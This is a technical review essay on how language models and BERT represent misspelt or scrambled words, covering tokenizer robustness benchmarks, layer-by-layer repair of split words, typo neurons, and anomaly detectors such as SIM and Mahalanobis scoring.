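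It is therefore a big step from a rank correlation of 0.5 to "half the semantic identity lost". A correlation isn't a percentage of meaning, and Matthews and colleagues give no baseline for it. Two useful baselines would be the rank correlation between unrelated words and between uses of the same word in different passages. If the second were also around 0.5, a typo would change a word's vector about as much as moving the word to another passage does.

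The GPT-2 and BLOOM results are also hard to interpret because these models learn to predict the next token. The last-layer vector at "part" therefore serves mainly to predict what comes after "part". Averaging over the three pieces of "partfcles" blends three different predictions, so comparing the average with the single vector of "particles" is weak evidence of whether the model understood the word. Matthews and colleagues note that people don't typically use these two models for word embeddings, and that averaging the last layer may not be the best procedure. Their comparisons within one model, such as the finding that words of few tokens move most, are more reliable than absolute figures such as the 40% to 60%.

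### The same typos with fourteen tokenizers

If re-splitting does the damage, changing the tokenizer should change the damage. Ordinary models are no use for testing this, because they also differ in size, design and training data. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, with the same design, the same starting values and the same mix of training text, so that only the tokenizer differed. The models learned to predict the next token. (Each trained on 100 billion tokens, which is more text for some tokenizers than for others, but a check with equal amounts of text gave similar results.)

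The test consists of very easy questions with four possible answers, such as "The number of continents on Earth is". Native speakers then wrote corrupted versions of each. The score is the share of its accuracy that a model loses, so a model that falls from 95% correct to 76% gets 0.20. These are the losses for four kinds of letter error in English, for some of the tokenizers, with an average that weights the four equally:

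| Tokenizer | Typos ("doctro") | Neighbouring key | Deleted letter | Spelling mistakes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Comma | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| ByT5 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Phi-3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
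| All fourteen | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

TokenMonster and Comma lose least overall. On typos alone, TokenMonster ties with Llama-3.2, and GPT-4o's tokenizer loses most. ByT5, which reads bytes instead of word pieces, does best on spelling mistakes. But the order changes from column to column, and the test has only 1,180 English items over 42 kinds of change. That is about 28 per kind, so the gap between 0.08 and 0.24 on typos comes to four or five questions. The results show that some tokenizers cope better than others, but they are weak evidence for the exact ranking.

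Altıntaş and colleagues observe that tokenizers which keep whole words together tend to be harmed more by noise, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. This agrees with the finding about single-token words, though the evidence here is the models' answers rather than their vectors. Yet they found no significant correlation between how finely a tokenizer cuts words and how well its model did on the benchmark. Llama-3.2's tokenizer keeps "doctor" whole and cuts "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro", but it still has one of the two lowest losses on typos. They suggest that TokenMonster does well because it gives the same word the same tokens more consistently, for example with and without a space in front. TokenMonster also scores lower on the clean English questions, at 0.88 against an average of 0.95.

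A wrong letter can cause errors even when it doesn't change how the tokenizer splits the word. When "week" became "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", six of the fourteen models got the answer wrong, although both words are whole tokens.

The larger models in the same paper are the strongest evidence against the alarming reading. With the Llama-3.2 tokenizer, the loss on English noise (including typos, scanning errors and missing spaces) was 0.20 at 300 million parameters, 0.15 at one billion and 0.09 at seven billion. Twenty publicly available models, most of which had much longer training, lost 0.06 on average, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, did slightly better on the noisy questions than on the clean ones. Meta's own one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 lost 0.08, about half as much as the TokSuite model of the same size and tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer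 matters more than size or training. This fits their average over all kinds of change, which barely varies with size, but it doesn't fit English typos. The released Llama splits "doctro" as badly as its small TokSuite counterpart does, but still answers correctly.

The questions are easy, and a model can still complete "The largest planet in the Solar System is" when a word or two is damaged. Harder tasks are more sensitive to errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* cites Gan and colleagues' finding that a few typos in reasoning problems substantially reduced large language models' performance. Spelling mistakes also do more harm in other languages than in English in TokSuite, where they lowered the fourteen models' scores by an average of 0.22 in Turkish and 0.14 in English.

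## Whether the network repairs a misspelt word

Meta's Llama-3.2 cuts "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro" and still answers correctly, so its layers must recover much of the intended word from the pieces. The smoothing argument holds only if this recovery is almost complete, but the displacement results suggest that it usually isn't, even with 100 words of context. Several groups have examined networks layer by layer to see how complete the recovery is.

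### How the pieces could become a word again

All these models are transformers, a type of network in which each layer changes a token's vector in two steps. Attention adds information from other tokens, in proportions that the network computes for each input. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately and adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it.

For example, Llama 2's tokenizer splits "develoment" into "de", "vel" and "oment". In the early layers, attention can carry information from "de" and "vel" into the vector of "oment". The feed-forward network can respond to that combination by adding something close to the vector of "development". Attention in later layers can add evidence from the sentence, such as the preceding word "economic". If every step works, the vector of "oment" ends up close to the one "development" would have had.

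In a generative model, which predicts the next token, only the last piece can hold the repaired word, because the vectors for "de" and "vel" contain no information from later text. The averages that Matthews and colleagues took for GPT-2 and BLOOM therefore mix any repaired vector with others that the network could not have repaired.

### Joining pieces when every letter is right

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied the joining step without typos. They took words that the tokenizer keeps whole, cut them in two, and measured the cosine between the vector of the second piece and that of the whole word at layer 30 of 32 in Llama2-7B. The cosine depended heavily on the cut. It was 0.91 for "poor" cut into "po" + "or", but only 0.48 for "error" cut into "err" + "or".

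To locate the cause, the researchers copied internal values from a successful run into a failed one and checked whether the failed run then produced the successful run's word. For pairs with the same second piece, such as "poor" and "error", copying the output of attention in layer 1 (counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap. For pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying attention closed only 1%, while copying the output of the feed-forward network in layer 1 closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the first piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the second.

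Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve generative models they tested. Models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama 2, closed 80% of the gap within 1 to 5 layers. GPT-2 and others that learn a separate vector for each position took 5 to 10 layers. Longer words took more layers. In Llama2-7B, words split into two pieces reached that point by layer 2, and words split into six pieces reached it by layer 6.

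When joining fails, the network seems to treat the last piece as the start of a new word. After "advance" + "d", Llama2-7B predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet". The split version of a word led to the same most likely next token as the whole word 78% of the time in the best-joined fifth of words and 24% of the time in the worst-joined fifth. If joining often fails on correctly spelt words, it is unlikely to be reliable on misspelt ones.

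### What happens to typos

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested typos directly in *From Tokens to Words*. They propose that language models have an "inner lexicon", a store of words they can recognise from their pieces, which is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. They took single-token words from Wikipedia text and either split them into two to five pieces or gave them one typo (two neighbouring letters swapped, a letter deleted or a letter added). They gave the model each altered word with the 100 tokens that came before it in the text. At every layer, they compared the vector of the word's last piece with the starting vectors of every token in the vocabulary and counted a success if the nearest one belonged to the intended word.

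| Input to Llama2-7B | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letters, split artificially | over 80% | 93% |
| One typo | about 40% | 66% |

Both kinds of input reach the network in several pieces, so the wrong letters probably cause most of the difference between the rows. Recovery peaked around layer 15 of 32 in both cases and then declined, possibly because the later layers shift the vector towards predicting the next token. Matthews and colleagues' last-layer figures for GPT-2 and BLOOM may therefore understate the repair. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B also showed this pattern across their layers, and the first two recovered more words.

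The 40% figure can overstate or understate repair. A vector can be nearer to "development" than to any other token and still be far from it, so a success doesn't mean complete repair. A failure may be a near miss, such as a vector closest to "developments". Comparing vectors directly can also miss information that later layers would use. In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) instead ran a single vector through the remaining layers while blocking attention to all other tokens. In most of the 18 language models they tested, this recovered the target concepts more often than direct comparison did, and generally from earlier layers.

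The typo test covers only words that have a token of their own. For words that normally take several tokens, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the vector of the last token into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model repeated 64% of the words at the best layers and 77% in at least one layer. It failed on the other 23% at every layer, although they were spelt correctly. If the network has no entry for a rare word, it cannot correct a misspelling of that word.

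Kaplan and colleagues' evidence on the mechanism agrees with the two steps above. In layers 1 and 2, the last piece of a split word attended to the piece before it more than a whole word attends to the token before it. In the following layers, it attended less than a whole word does. They then blocked the feed-forward updates that carried the whole word, which involved about 5% of the layers. For words split at a suffix, such as "eat" + "ing", recovery of the whole word fell from 85% to 18%, while blocking random updates had little effect. When country names were split, the model named the right capital 88% of the time, but only 41% after this blocking and 74% after random blocking. All of these interventions used correctly spelt words, so they show how the network rebuilds a split word but are only indirect evidence of how it rebuilds a misspelt one.

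### Neurons and attention heads that respond to typos

A network could also have parts that deal specifically with errors. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, searched for them in ten generative models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". The researchers used only definitions that the model could solve when they were spelt correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word, as in "youneg".

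Since a typo also changes the number of tokens, they added a control in which the correct word was split into as many pieces as the misspelt one. A neuron (one of the numbers inside a feed-forward network) counted as a "typo neuron" if it was among the 0.5% whose activity on misspelt words most exceeded its activity on both clean and split ones. They then set these neurons to zero, and in a comparison run an equal number of random ones. The table gives the accuracy on clean definitions, followed by the accuracy on definitions with one typo:

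| Model | All neurons active | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.83 / 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.92 / 0.82 |

The typo neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but they are not specialised for repairing typos. Turning them off lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy by 16 points on clean definitions and 13 on misspelt ones. Accuracy fell more on misspelt text than on clean text in only three of the ten models, all from the Qwen family. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons also process grammar and word structure in general, and note that their method can't separate neurons that fix typos from neurons whose activity the typo has disturbed.

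Gemma 2 had many typo neurons in the first fifth of its layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in the last fifth. All three model families also had many in the layers between, and Tsuji and colleagues think these middle neurons use the wider context to repair typos. That interpretation relies on earlier work about what middle layers generally do, since the experiment didn't vary the context.

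The evidence that special attention heads (the units, several per layer, that carry out attention) handle typos is weaker. The heads that changed most on misspelt input, called typo heads here, spread their attention more widely instead of focusing on particular tokens. But removing them from Gemma 2 27B left an accuracy of 0.67 on misspelt definitions, compared with 0.33 after removing the same number of random heads. The typo heads mattered more than random ones only in some of the smaller models.

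Larger models within a family handled typos better. With one typo, accuracy was 0.86, 0.93 and 0.95 for the three sizes of Gemma 2. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports a similar trend for complete tasks in several languages, where a 10% typo rate lowered performance by 9.9% for the small Gemma models and 3.7% for the large ones. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues measured how much the text generated by the smallest GPT-2 differed after clean and corrupted passages, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The difference was 0.51 with keyboard typos in 5% of the letters and 0.18 with 5% of the tokens replaced by random ones. These are not equal amounts of corruption, because typos in 5% of the letters damage far more than 5% of the words. They also compared the two versions layer by layer and found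 the lowest similarity for letter errors. But as they point out, a typo shifts the positions of all later tokens, so much of that comparison is between different words.

### Word form or context?

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, varied spelling and context separately. They used three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, and 7,556 passages, each with a target word of at least ten letters that was normally a single token. They scrambled none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the target word's inner letters. With half scrambled, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". They also replaced from none to all of the surrounding words with underscores. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector of the scrambled word's last token and that of the intact word.

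The two vectors were unrelated in the first layer, but the score rose with depth and ended at about 0.5 for fully scrambled words. Wang and colleagues call the recovery "near-perfect" when only a quarter of the letters were scrambled, but they also write that full scrambling lagged by 30%, which would put the lighter condition at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. They give no score for an unrelated word, so it is unclear how much of the 0.5 is recovery. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the score of heavily scrambled words fell again in the later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger model may reinterpret such a string as something else instead of matching it to the original word.

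Context made almost no difference. The curves with full context and with no context nearly coincided, except for a slight drop without context when the scrambling was light. Kaplan and colleagues found only slightly lower recovery without context, and Matthews and colleagues found little benefit from context in several generative models. These results are a problem for the smoothing argument, which relies on context.

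One objection is that the test leaves little need for context. "Relatinioshp" can only be "relationship", whereas a short scrambled word may be ambiguous. But this doesn't explain the result for full scrambling, where context could have raised the score a lot. Llama's left-to-right processing may be a better explanation there. In the test sentence, a football club profits from "its good relatinioshp with the dictator", and the helpful words "with the dictator" come after the misspelt word, so they can't affect its vector.

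Wang and colleagues also report that some attention heads, which they call form-sensitive, attend more to a word's own pieces as the scrambling increases. But their measure adds up the attention to all of a word's pieces, and a badly scrambled word probably has more of them, so some of the increase may come from summing over more pieces.

Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, measured how much ambiguity scrambling creates. ("Typoglycemia" is a popular name for people's ability to read words with jumbled inner letters.) They put the inner letters of every word in the British National Corpus into alphabetical order and looked for words that became identical, such as "form" and "from" or "could" and "cloud". Only 1,372 of about 1.1 million distinct words (0.12%) became identical to another word. Sorting all the letters, including the first and last, raised the share to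 1.27%.

These shares give a rare surname the same weight as "from", so they understate how often collisions occur in running text. The colliding words occur 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in a corpus of roughly 100 million words, which is one running word in 40. When all letters are sorted, colliding words make up more than a third of the text, since "with", "there" and "who" all collide with something.

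To test whether context separates the colliding words, Sperduti and Moreo blanked them out and checked which candidate BERT rated as most likely. It chose correctly in 96.6% of cases, and in 97.0% with all letters sorted. They don't report the accuracy of always choosing the more common word, which would be a strong baseline for pairs like "from" and "form". BERT did badly on some pairs of about equally common words, choosing correctly 39% of the time between "spectre" and "sceptre". The rest of the sentence was spelt correctly, and BERT saw a blank instead of the scrambled word. The result therefore shows that context contains the information needed for a repair, but not whether BERT uses it to repair a misspelt word it sees.

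### Encoders such as BERT

All the layer-by-layer evidence above comes from generative models, while the smoothing claim is based on BERT. BERT is better placed to repair misspelt words, because it reads the words on both sides and its training included some random replacements. But each replacement swapped one token for another, whereas a typo usually turns one token into three or four, and BERT was never trained to recombine these into one word.

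BERT can learn to correct spelling if trained to do so. In *NeuSpell* (2020), a toolkit for spelling correction, a BERT model trained on artificial errors corrected 77% and 82% of the misspelt words in two sets of natural mistakes. With less realistic training errors, it corrected 61% and 70%. The network can evidently use form and context to identify most intended words, but much of that ability may come from the training on corrections.

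Sperduti and Moreo also trained three small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia. The first was trained on normal text, the second on text with each word's inner letters sorted, and the third on text with all of each word's letters sorted. Sorting applied only to words of four or more letters. On GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, the models averaged 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694 respectively. With four times as much training, the second model reached 0.709, while the third stayed at 0.694. The models trained on sorted text are not repairing words either, because sorting always gives a word the same new spelling. The tokenizer is built on the sorted text and gives "tehy" its own token, so the model learns "tehy" just as another model learns "they".

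The best evidence on plain BERT is still the measurement by Matthews and colleagues, in which context helped notably but far from completely. This is consistent with the network partially repairing misspelt words.

### Understanding a word without losing the error

Partial repair can be enough for a correct answer. Suppose the vectors of a misspelt word and the correct word both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.8. The misspelt word's vector is then the sum of a part of length 0.8 in the direction of the correct word's vector and a perpendicular part of length 0.6 ($0.8^2+0.6^2=1$). Later layers may need only the first part to answer a question about the word. The second part may be random noise, but it could also consistently indicate that the word was misspelt.

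Successfully joining a word's pieces may erase some of the record of its spelling from the last piece. Busigin and Pinter cite Feucht and colleagues (2024), who found that when a word is split into several pieces, the last one loses information about the preceding ones in the early layers. In a generative model, though, the earlier pieces keep their own vectors, which the rest of the word can't alter, and a detector that merges all the pieces would include them. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the last piece's vector in the middle layers distinguishes real words from invented ones with 89% accuracy, so joining the pieces doesn't make every string look like a word.

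## Whether the trace of an error is lost or only missed

A partly repaired word still differs from its correct spelling, so a detector could in principle use that difference to find the error. TokenCore mostly failed to. Either BERT's layers had removed the information, so that no detector could recover it from the vectors, or the vectors still contained it and the nearest-neighbour distance did not capture it.

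A detector that finds errors from the vectors alone shows that the vectors keep a trace of those errors, as long as its success doesn't come from a side effect of how researchers prepared the vectors. Failure is much weaker evidence that the trace is lost, because another detector might succeed.

### A long move and a low score

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and a correctly spelt word had the vector (1, 0). A typo moves it to (0, 1). The distance between the two vectors is 1.41 and their cosine is 0, so they are as far apart as two unrelated words. But if the memory bank contains a normal word at (0.1, 0.99), the misspelling's anomaly score, which is the distance to its nearest neighbour, is only 0.1. A correct word on an unusual topic could easily score higher.

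An embedding can also keep a clear trace of an error that the nearest-neighbour distance misses. Suppose 100 normal words lie scattered between −10 and 10 on the first axis and almost exactly at 0 on the second, and every typo adds 0.1 to the second number. This shift is tiny compared with most distances between words, yet the second number alone would identify every misspelling. A new normal word lies about 0.1 from its nearest neighbour on average and a misspelt one about 0.15, so many normal words would lie farther from their nearest neighbour than misspelt ones do.

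### How a difference drowns in 768 dimensions

The squared Euclidean distance between two BERT vectors is a sum of 768 squared differences, and a few telling differences can disappear in it. Suppose each number varies among normal words with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. Now let an error shift 8 of the 768 numbers by 3 each, which adds 8 × 9 = 72 to the average squared distance:

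| | All 768 dimensions | The 8 affected dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance between two normal vectors | 1,536 | 16 |
| Standard deviation of that distance | 78 | 8 |
| Added by the error | 72 | 72 |
| AUROC when comparing with one normal vector | about 0.74 | above 0.99 |

Over all dimensions, the error adds less than one standard deviation, so many normal words lie further away than the word with the error. Within the eight dimensions, the error adds nine standard deviations.

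In real embeddings, the dimensions are correlated and vary by different amounts, and nobody has shown that spelling errors affect only a few of them. Yan and colleagues assume that subtle errors do, and point to a t-SNE plot in which anomalous words sit among the normal ones. t-SNE arranges vectors on a page so that near neighbours stay near, but it calculates the neighbours from all the dimensions. The plot therefore only confirms that overall distance fails to separate anomalous words from normal ones. It can't show which dimensions carry the signal.

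A classifier can read a property from a vector even when the property makes up very little of it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found that a classifier could still recognise speech sounds from the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, although the sounds accounted for a negligible share of the variance in those layers. Differences in the sounds would hardly affect a distance computed over the whole vector.

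### SIM, a detector that learns which dimensions matter

Yan and colleagues designed SIM to solve the dilution problem without retraining BERT. SIM splits a word's vector into equal parts, for example eight parts of 96 numbers, and uses attention to mix them much as a transformer mixes tokens. A small two-layer network then turns the result into an anomaly score. The split is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect BERT to store related information in neighbouring dimensions, but the final network receives all the parts and can give weight to any of them.

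A network needs examples of both classes to learn from, and in one-class detection there are no anomalies. SIM makes substitutes, called pseudo-anomalies, out of normal vectors. For a normal vector $z_i$, it finds the $K$ nearest neighbours in the current batch of words and adds up the differences,

$$r_i=\sum_{j}(z_i-z_j),$$

which gives a direction away from the neighbours. It then moves the vector in that direction by the average distance to the neighbours, $\bar d_i$, times a setting $\beta$:

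$$z_i'=z_i+\beta\,\bar d_i\,\frac{r_i}{\lVert r_i\rVert}.$$

Finally, it brings the vector back to its original distance from the batch's centre $\mu$:

$$\tilde z_i=\mu+(z_i'-\mu)\,\frac{\lVert z_i-\mu\rVert}{\lVert z_i'-\mu\rVert}.$$

For example, with a centre at (0, 0), a word at (3, 4), a single neighbour at (4, 3) and $\beta=1$, the push moves the word to (2, 5). The last step brings it to about (1.86, 4.64), which is again 5 from the centre but 2.7 from the neighbour, up from 1.4. Without the last step, the network could just learn that anomalies lie far from the centre.

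The loss for a word with score $s$ is $|s|$ if the word is normal and $\max(0,\,a-s)$ if it is a pseudo-anomaly. Training therefore pushes normal scores towards 0 and pseudo-anomaly scores up to at least $a$. Yan and colleagues first standardise the scores, using the mean and standard deviation of 5,000 random draws from a standard normal distribution. Those values are always close to 0 and 1, so this step changes almost nothing, although they present it as giving the scores a statistical meaning.

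No misspelling, gibberish or grammar error enters the training. Yan and colleagues tested SIM on the same three datasets and frozen BERT vectors as the older detectors, and also removed its components one at a time. These are the word-level AUROC scores, with AUPRC in brackets where they report it:

| Detector | Gibberish in messages | Negative words in reviews | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
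| TokenCore | 0.70 (0.014) | 0.82 (0.048) | 0.64 (0.038) |
| SIM | 0.98 (0.287) | 0.75 (0.178) | 0.72 (0.052) |
| SIM with a plain network instead of attention | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| SIM with random noise instead of the push from neighbours | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| SIM with an ordinary classification loss | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

SIM found a trace of gibberish in the vectors that TokenCore had missed. On average, about two in seven of its flags were correct. With SIM, gibberish is much easier to find than negative words, so the ranking that led to the smoothing claim no longer holds.

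The reduced versions show that a detector can fail even when the vectors still carry a trace of the error. A plain network trained on the same vectors and pseudo-anomalies did no better than chance on gibberish, so anyone who had tried only that network might have concluded that the trace was gone.

SIM also looks fragile. Gibberish detection worked best with a small $\beta$, and the other two tasks with a larger one, so a user who doesn't know what kind of error to expect can't choose the right setting. If Yan and colleagues chose $\beta$ by looking at the test scores, their figures overstate how well SIM would work in practice. That matters less for whether a trace exists, because tuning a setting or two could hardly produce 0.98 from vectors that contained no trace of the error.

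Grammar errors remain harder. An AUROC of 0.72 improves on 0.64, but with about thirty wrong words in the test, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.62 to 0.82, which includes the earlier score. The AUPRC of 0.052 means that about one flag in 19 is correct, against a chance level near 0.03. The dataset may be part of the difficulty. Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, look for the anomalies, and it scored 0.92 on gibberish but 0.42 on grammar, which is below chance. A model that writes correct English should do better, so perhaps the labels or the scoring method penalise reasonable answers.

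SIM scores a whole document by its highest word score, because averaging would dilute the score of one bad word among many good ones. SIM's AUROC on messages with gibberish was 0.89, against 0.61 for TokenCore. Qian and colleagues warn that the maximum can overreact to a single noisy word.

### Might the detectors be counting pieces?

The doubt about ECOD's score on gibberish probably applies to SIM as well, because the maximum used to merge a word's pieces tends to grow with the number of pieces. For independent draws from a standard normal distribution, this maximum averages 0 for one piece, 0.56 for two and 1.16 for five.

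The effect is small in one dimension but could be very large over 768. If the dimensions were independent, the average of a one-piece word's 768 numbers would be 0, give or take 0.04, and that of a five-piece word would be 1.16, give or take 0.02. A detector could tell them apart by adding up the numbers, without any information about how BERT interpreted the string. Pieces of one word have related vectors, which shrinks the gap, but even with a correlation of 0.8 between pieces, the five-piece average would be about 0.52, still far above 0. Correlations between dimensions would widen the spread around these averages and make the two groups harder to separate.

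The grammar results fit this explanation, because a wrong "is" or "at" is a single piece like most normal words, and the maximum leaves it unchanged. TokenCore's weak score on gibberish fits less well. If five-piece words lay so far from one-piece words, gibberish would have close neighbours only if the memory bank also contained many words in several pieces, as a bank of text messages probably does. In that case, SIM must be separating gibberish from normal words that also have several pieces. It could do this from the number of pieces alone only if gibberish usually had more of them, which is plausible for strings like "Kjjjjggjgjytfd".

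Besides averaging the pieces, two other simple checks would help settle the question. One could score each word by its number of pieces and see how close the result comes to 0.98, or artificially split normal words into as many pieces as the gibberish has, as Tsuji and colleagues did in their search for typo neurons. If the number of pieces explained everything, the trace would come from the tokenizer and the merging step, and SIM's score would no longer be evidence about BERT's layers. The number of pieces would also be a poor guide to misspellings, because "Contelders" has three pieces in BERT, but so do many rare words that are spelled correctly.

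### Classifiers that have seen errors

Studies that use a single token's vector avoid the merging problem. Most of them train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from a network's internal vectors. A probe learns from labelled examples, so its task is easier than a one-class detector's. Its success shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that a detector without such examples would find it.

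The closest test of ordinary typos comes from Korean. Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, so one wrong key can turn a block into another valid block or break it into loose letters. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, put typos into 5% to 25% of the syllables in exam questions and gave the questions to four generative models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their probe used only the last token's vector, from the layer where clean and misspelt questions were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. They trained it on three kinds of typo and tested it on a fourth, with questions from a different collection.

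The average AUROC on the unseen kind of typo was between 0.91 and 0.94, depending on the model. Swapped letters were easiest to detect, at 0.97 to 0.99. The probe still reached 0.84 to 0.92 on missing final consonants, which always leave a valid syllable. These figures combine light and heavy corruption and cover whole questions, so they don't show that a probe could locate one misspelt word in a long text.

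Lee and Lee also tested whether the probe was only detecting that the model was about to answer wrongly. They compared the average shift caused by typos with the average difference between clean questions that the model got right and wrong. The two directions differed, and misspelt questions moved along the typo direction whether or not the model answered them correctly. A network can therefore answer a misspelt question correctly and still retain a clear sign that something was misspelt.

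Grammatical errors also leave a trace that a probe can detect. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged them by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. They trained a probe on the last token's vector in Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to separate damaged sentences from intact ones. They then tested the probe on sentences judged by linguists or native speakers, where the errors were much subtler than those in training.

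The probe beat the usual method, which treats a sentence as ungrammatical if the model gives it a low probability, even in languages absent from its training. With the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the English-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.83 on Swedish sentences and 0.70 on Italian ones, compared with 0.66 and 0.56 for sentence probability. The probe did worse than probability when the sentences were all grammatical and differed only in plausibility, so it isn't just a general detector of oddness. Still, scores of 0.6 to 0.8 are far below those for Korean typos, which supports the view that grammar errors leave a weaker trace than typos do.

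Wang and colleagues also looked for the signal in individual neurons. A probe limited to about ten of them, or 0.01% of the total, still worked well. Probes on random sets of the same size also picked up some signal but did worse. As in the dilution example, a handful of numbers held much of the useful information. These results come from generative models, though, and BERT may spread the signal differently.

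*Energy-Based Constraint Networks* (Shinde, 2026) is the study closest to the smoothing papers in its choice of model. It trains a larger network, with 7.4 million parameters, on frozen BERT vectors. Shinde damaged Wikipedia paragraphs in six ways, including shuffling sentences, negating claims and shifting tenses, and trained the network to give damaged paragraphs a higher score than intact ones. It ranked the two versions correctly for 93.4% of pairs with these kinds of damage, and for 87.2% with nine kinds it had never seen. Accuracy was 93% for a wrong singular or plural, one of the unseen kinds, and lowest for repeated sentences, at 44%. Misspellings were not among the fifteen kinds, and each test compared a paragraph with its own clean copy, which is easier than judging a paragraph alone.

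Shinde attributes the success on unseen damage to a direction that most types of damage share. For twelve of the fifteen types, the average shifts caused by the damage had pairwise cosines of 0.76 or more. Shinde measured these shifts inside the trained network, just before it computes its score, not in BERT. A network trained to separate damaged text from clean text tends to map all damage in one direction, so the finding doesn't show that BERT does the same.

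In a side experiment, Shinde replaced BERT with MiniLM, the small similarity-trained model, and found that shuffling the sentences of a paragraph moved its MiniLM vectors almost no distance. The network still picked out the shuffled version in 67% of pairs, compared with 84% for BERT. A model's vectors can therefore retain some information about a change that barely moves them.

### Layers, directions and length

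A one-class detector can't learn from examples of errors, but it can make better use of normal text than TokenCore does. In 2021, Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in 768 dimensions, to the token vectors of 1,000 normal sentences. They did this separately for each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. A token's score is its improbability under the Gaussian, which rises with the Mahalanobis distance from the mean $\mu$:

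$$d=\sqrt{(y-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much normal vectors vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Dividing by it gives more weight to shifts in directions where normal vectors vary little. If normal vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a shift of 1 along the second axis counts as ten standard deviations but barely changes the Euclidean distance.

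The method was tested on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, and a pair counted as right when the faulty sentence got the higher score. RoBERTa got 83% of pairs right with the full matrix and 75% with a matrix that treats all directions alike, which is equivalent to using the Euclidean distance from the mean. Both results used the same vectors, so the gap shows how much of the trace Euclidean distance can miss.

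The method detected wrong inflections more reliably than odd meanings, the opposite of what the smoothing claim predicts. With BERT, it chose the faulty sentence in 95% to 100% of pairs with a wrong inflection, such as "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", but in only 53% to 73% of pairs with an odd meaning, such as a plane that "laughed on the runway". In RoBERTa, wrong inflections raised the scores from layers 3 and 4, while odd meanings mostly did so only from layer 9. A newer study, *In Machina N400* (2025), also found that odd meanings are detected late in Phi-2, a small generative model from Microsoft. A classifier could tell sensible sentence endings from nonsensical ones only in layers 18 to 30, with a best AUROC of 0.72.

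This result doesn't refute TokenCore's finding that negative reviews are easier to detect than grammar errors. In a pair, the vocabulary and topic of the two sentences cancel out, whereas TokenCore compares each word with unrelated text. The "odd meanings" also differ, since a complaint about a restaurant is sensible English. But the result does show that BERT's vectors respond strongly and consistently to a wrong inflection, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training for meaning removes such errors.

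The method's accuracy also depended on the layer. It worked best with layer 9 of BERT, layer 11 of RoBERTa and layer 6 of XLNet, and its accuracy dropped sharply in the last layer of all three, so a detector that used only the last layer would miss some of the information available in earlier ones. The lowest layers mostly reflected how rare a token was, and a detector that used them would probably flag rare words along with misspelt ones.

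*Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation* (2026) reports that anomaly detection improved significantly after a simple processing step adapted existing embeddings to the assumptions of distance-based detectors. This step can't add information about the text, so the embeddings must already have contained information that the detectors weren't using. Most of the experiments used classification tasks recast as anomaly detection, so the gains are more about detecting unusual content than misspellings.

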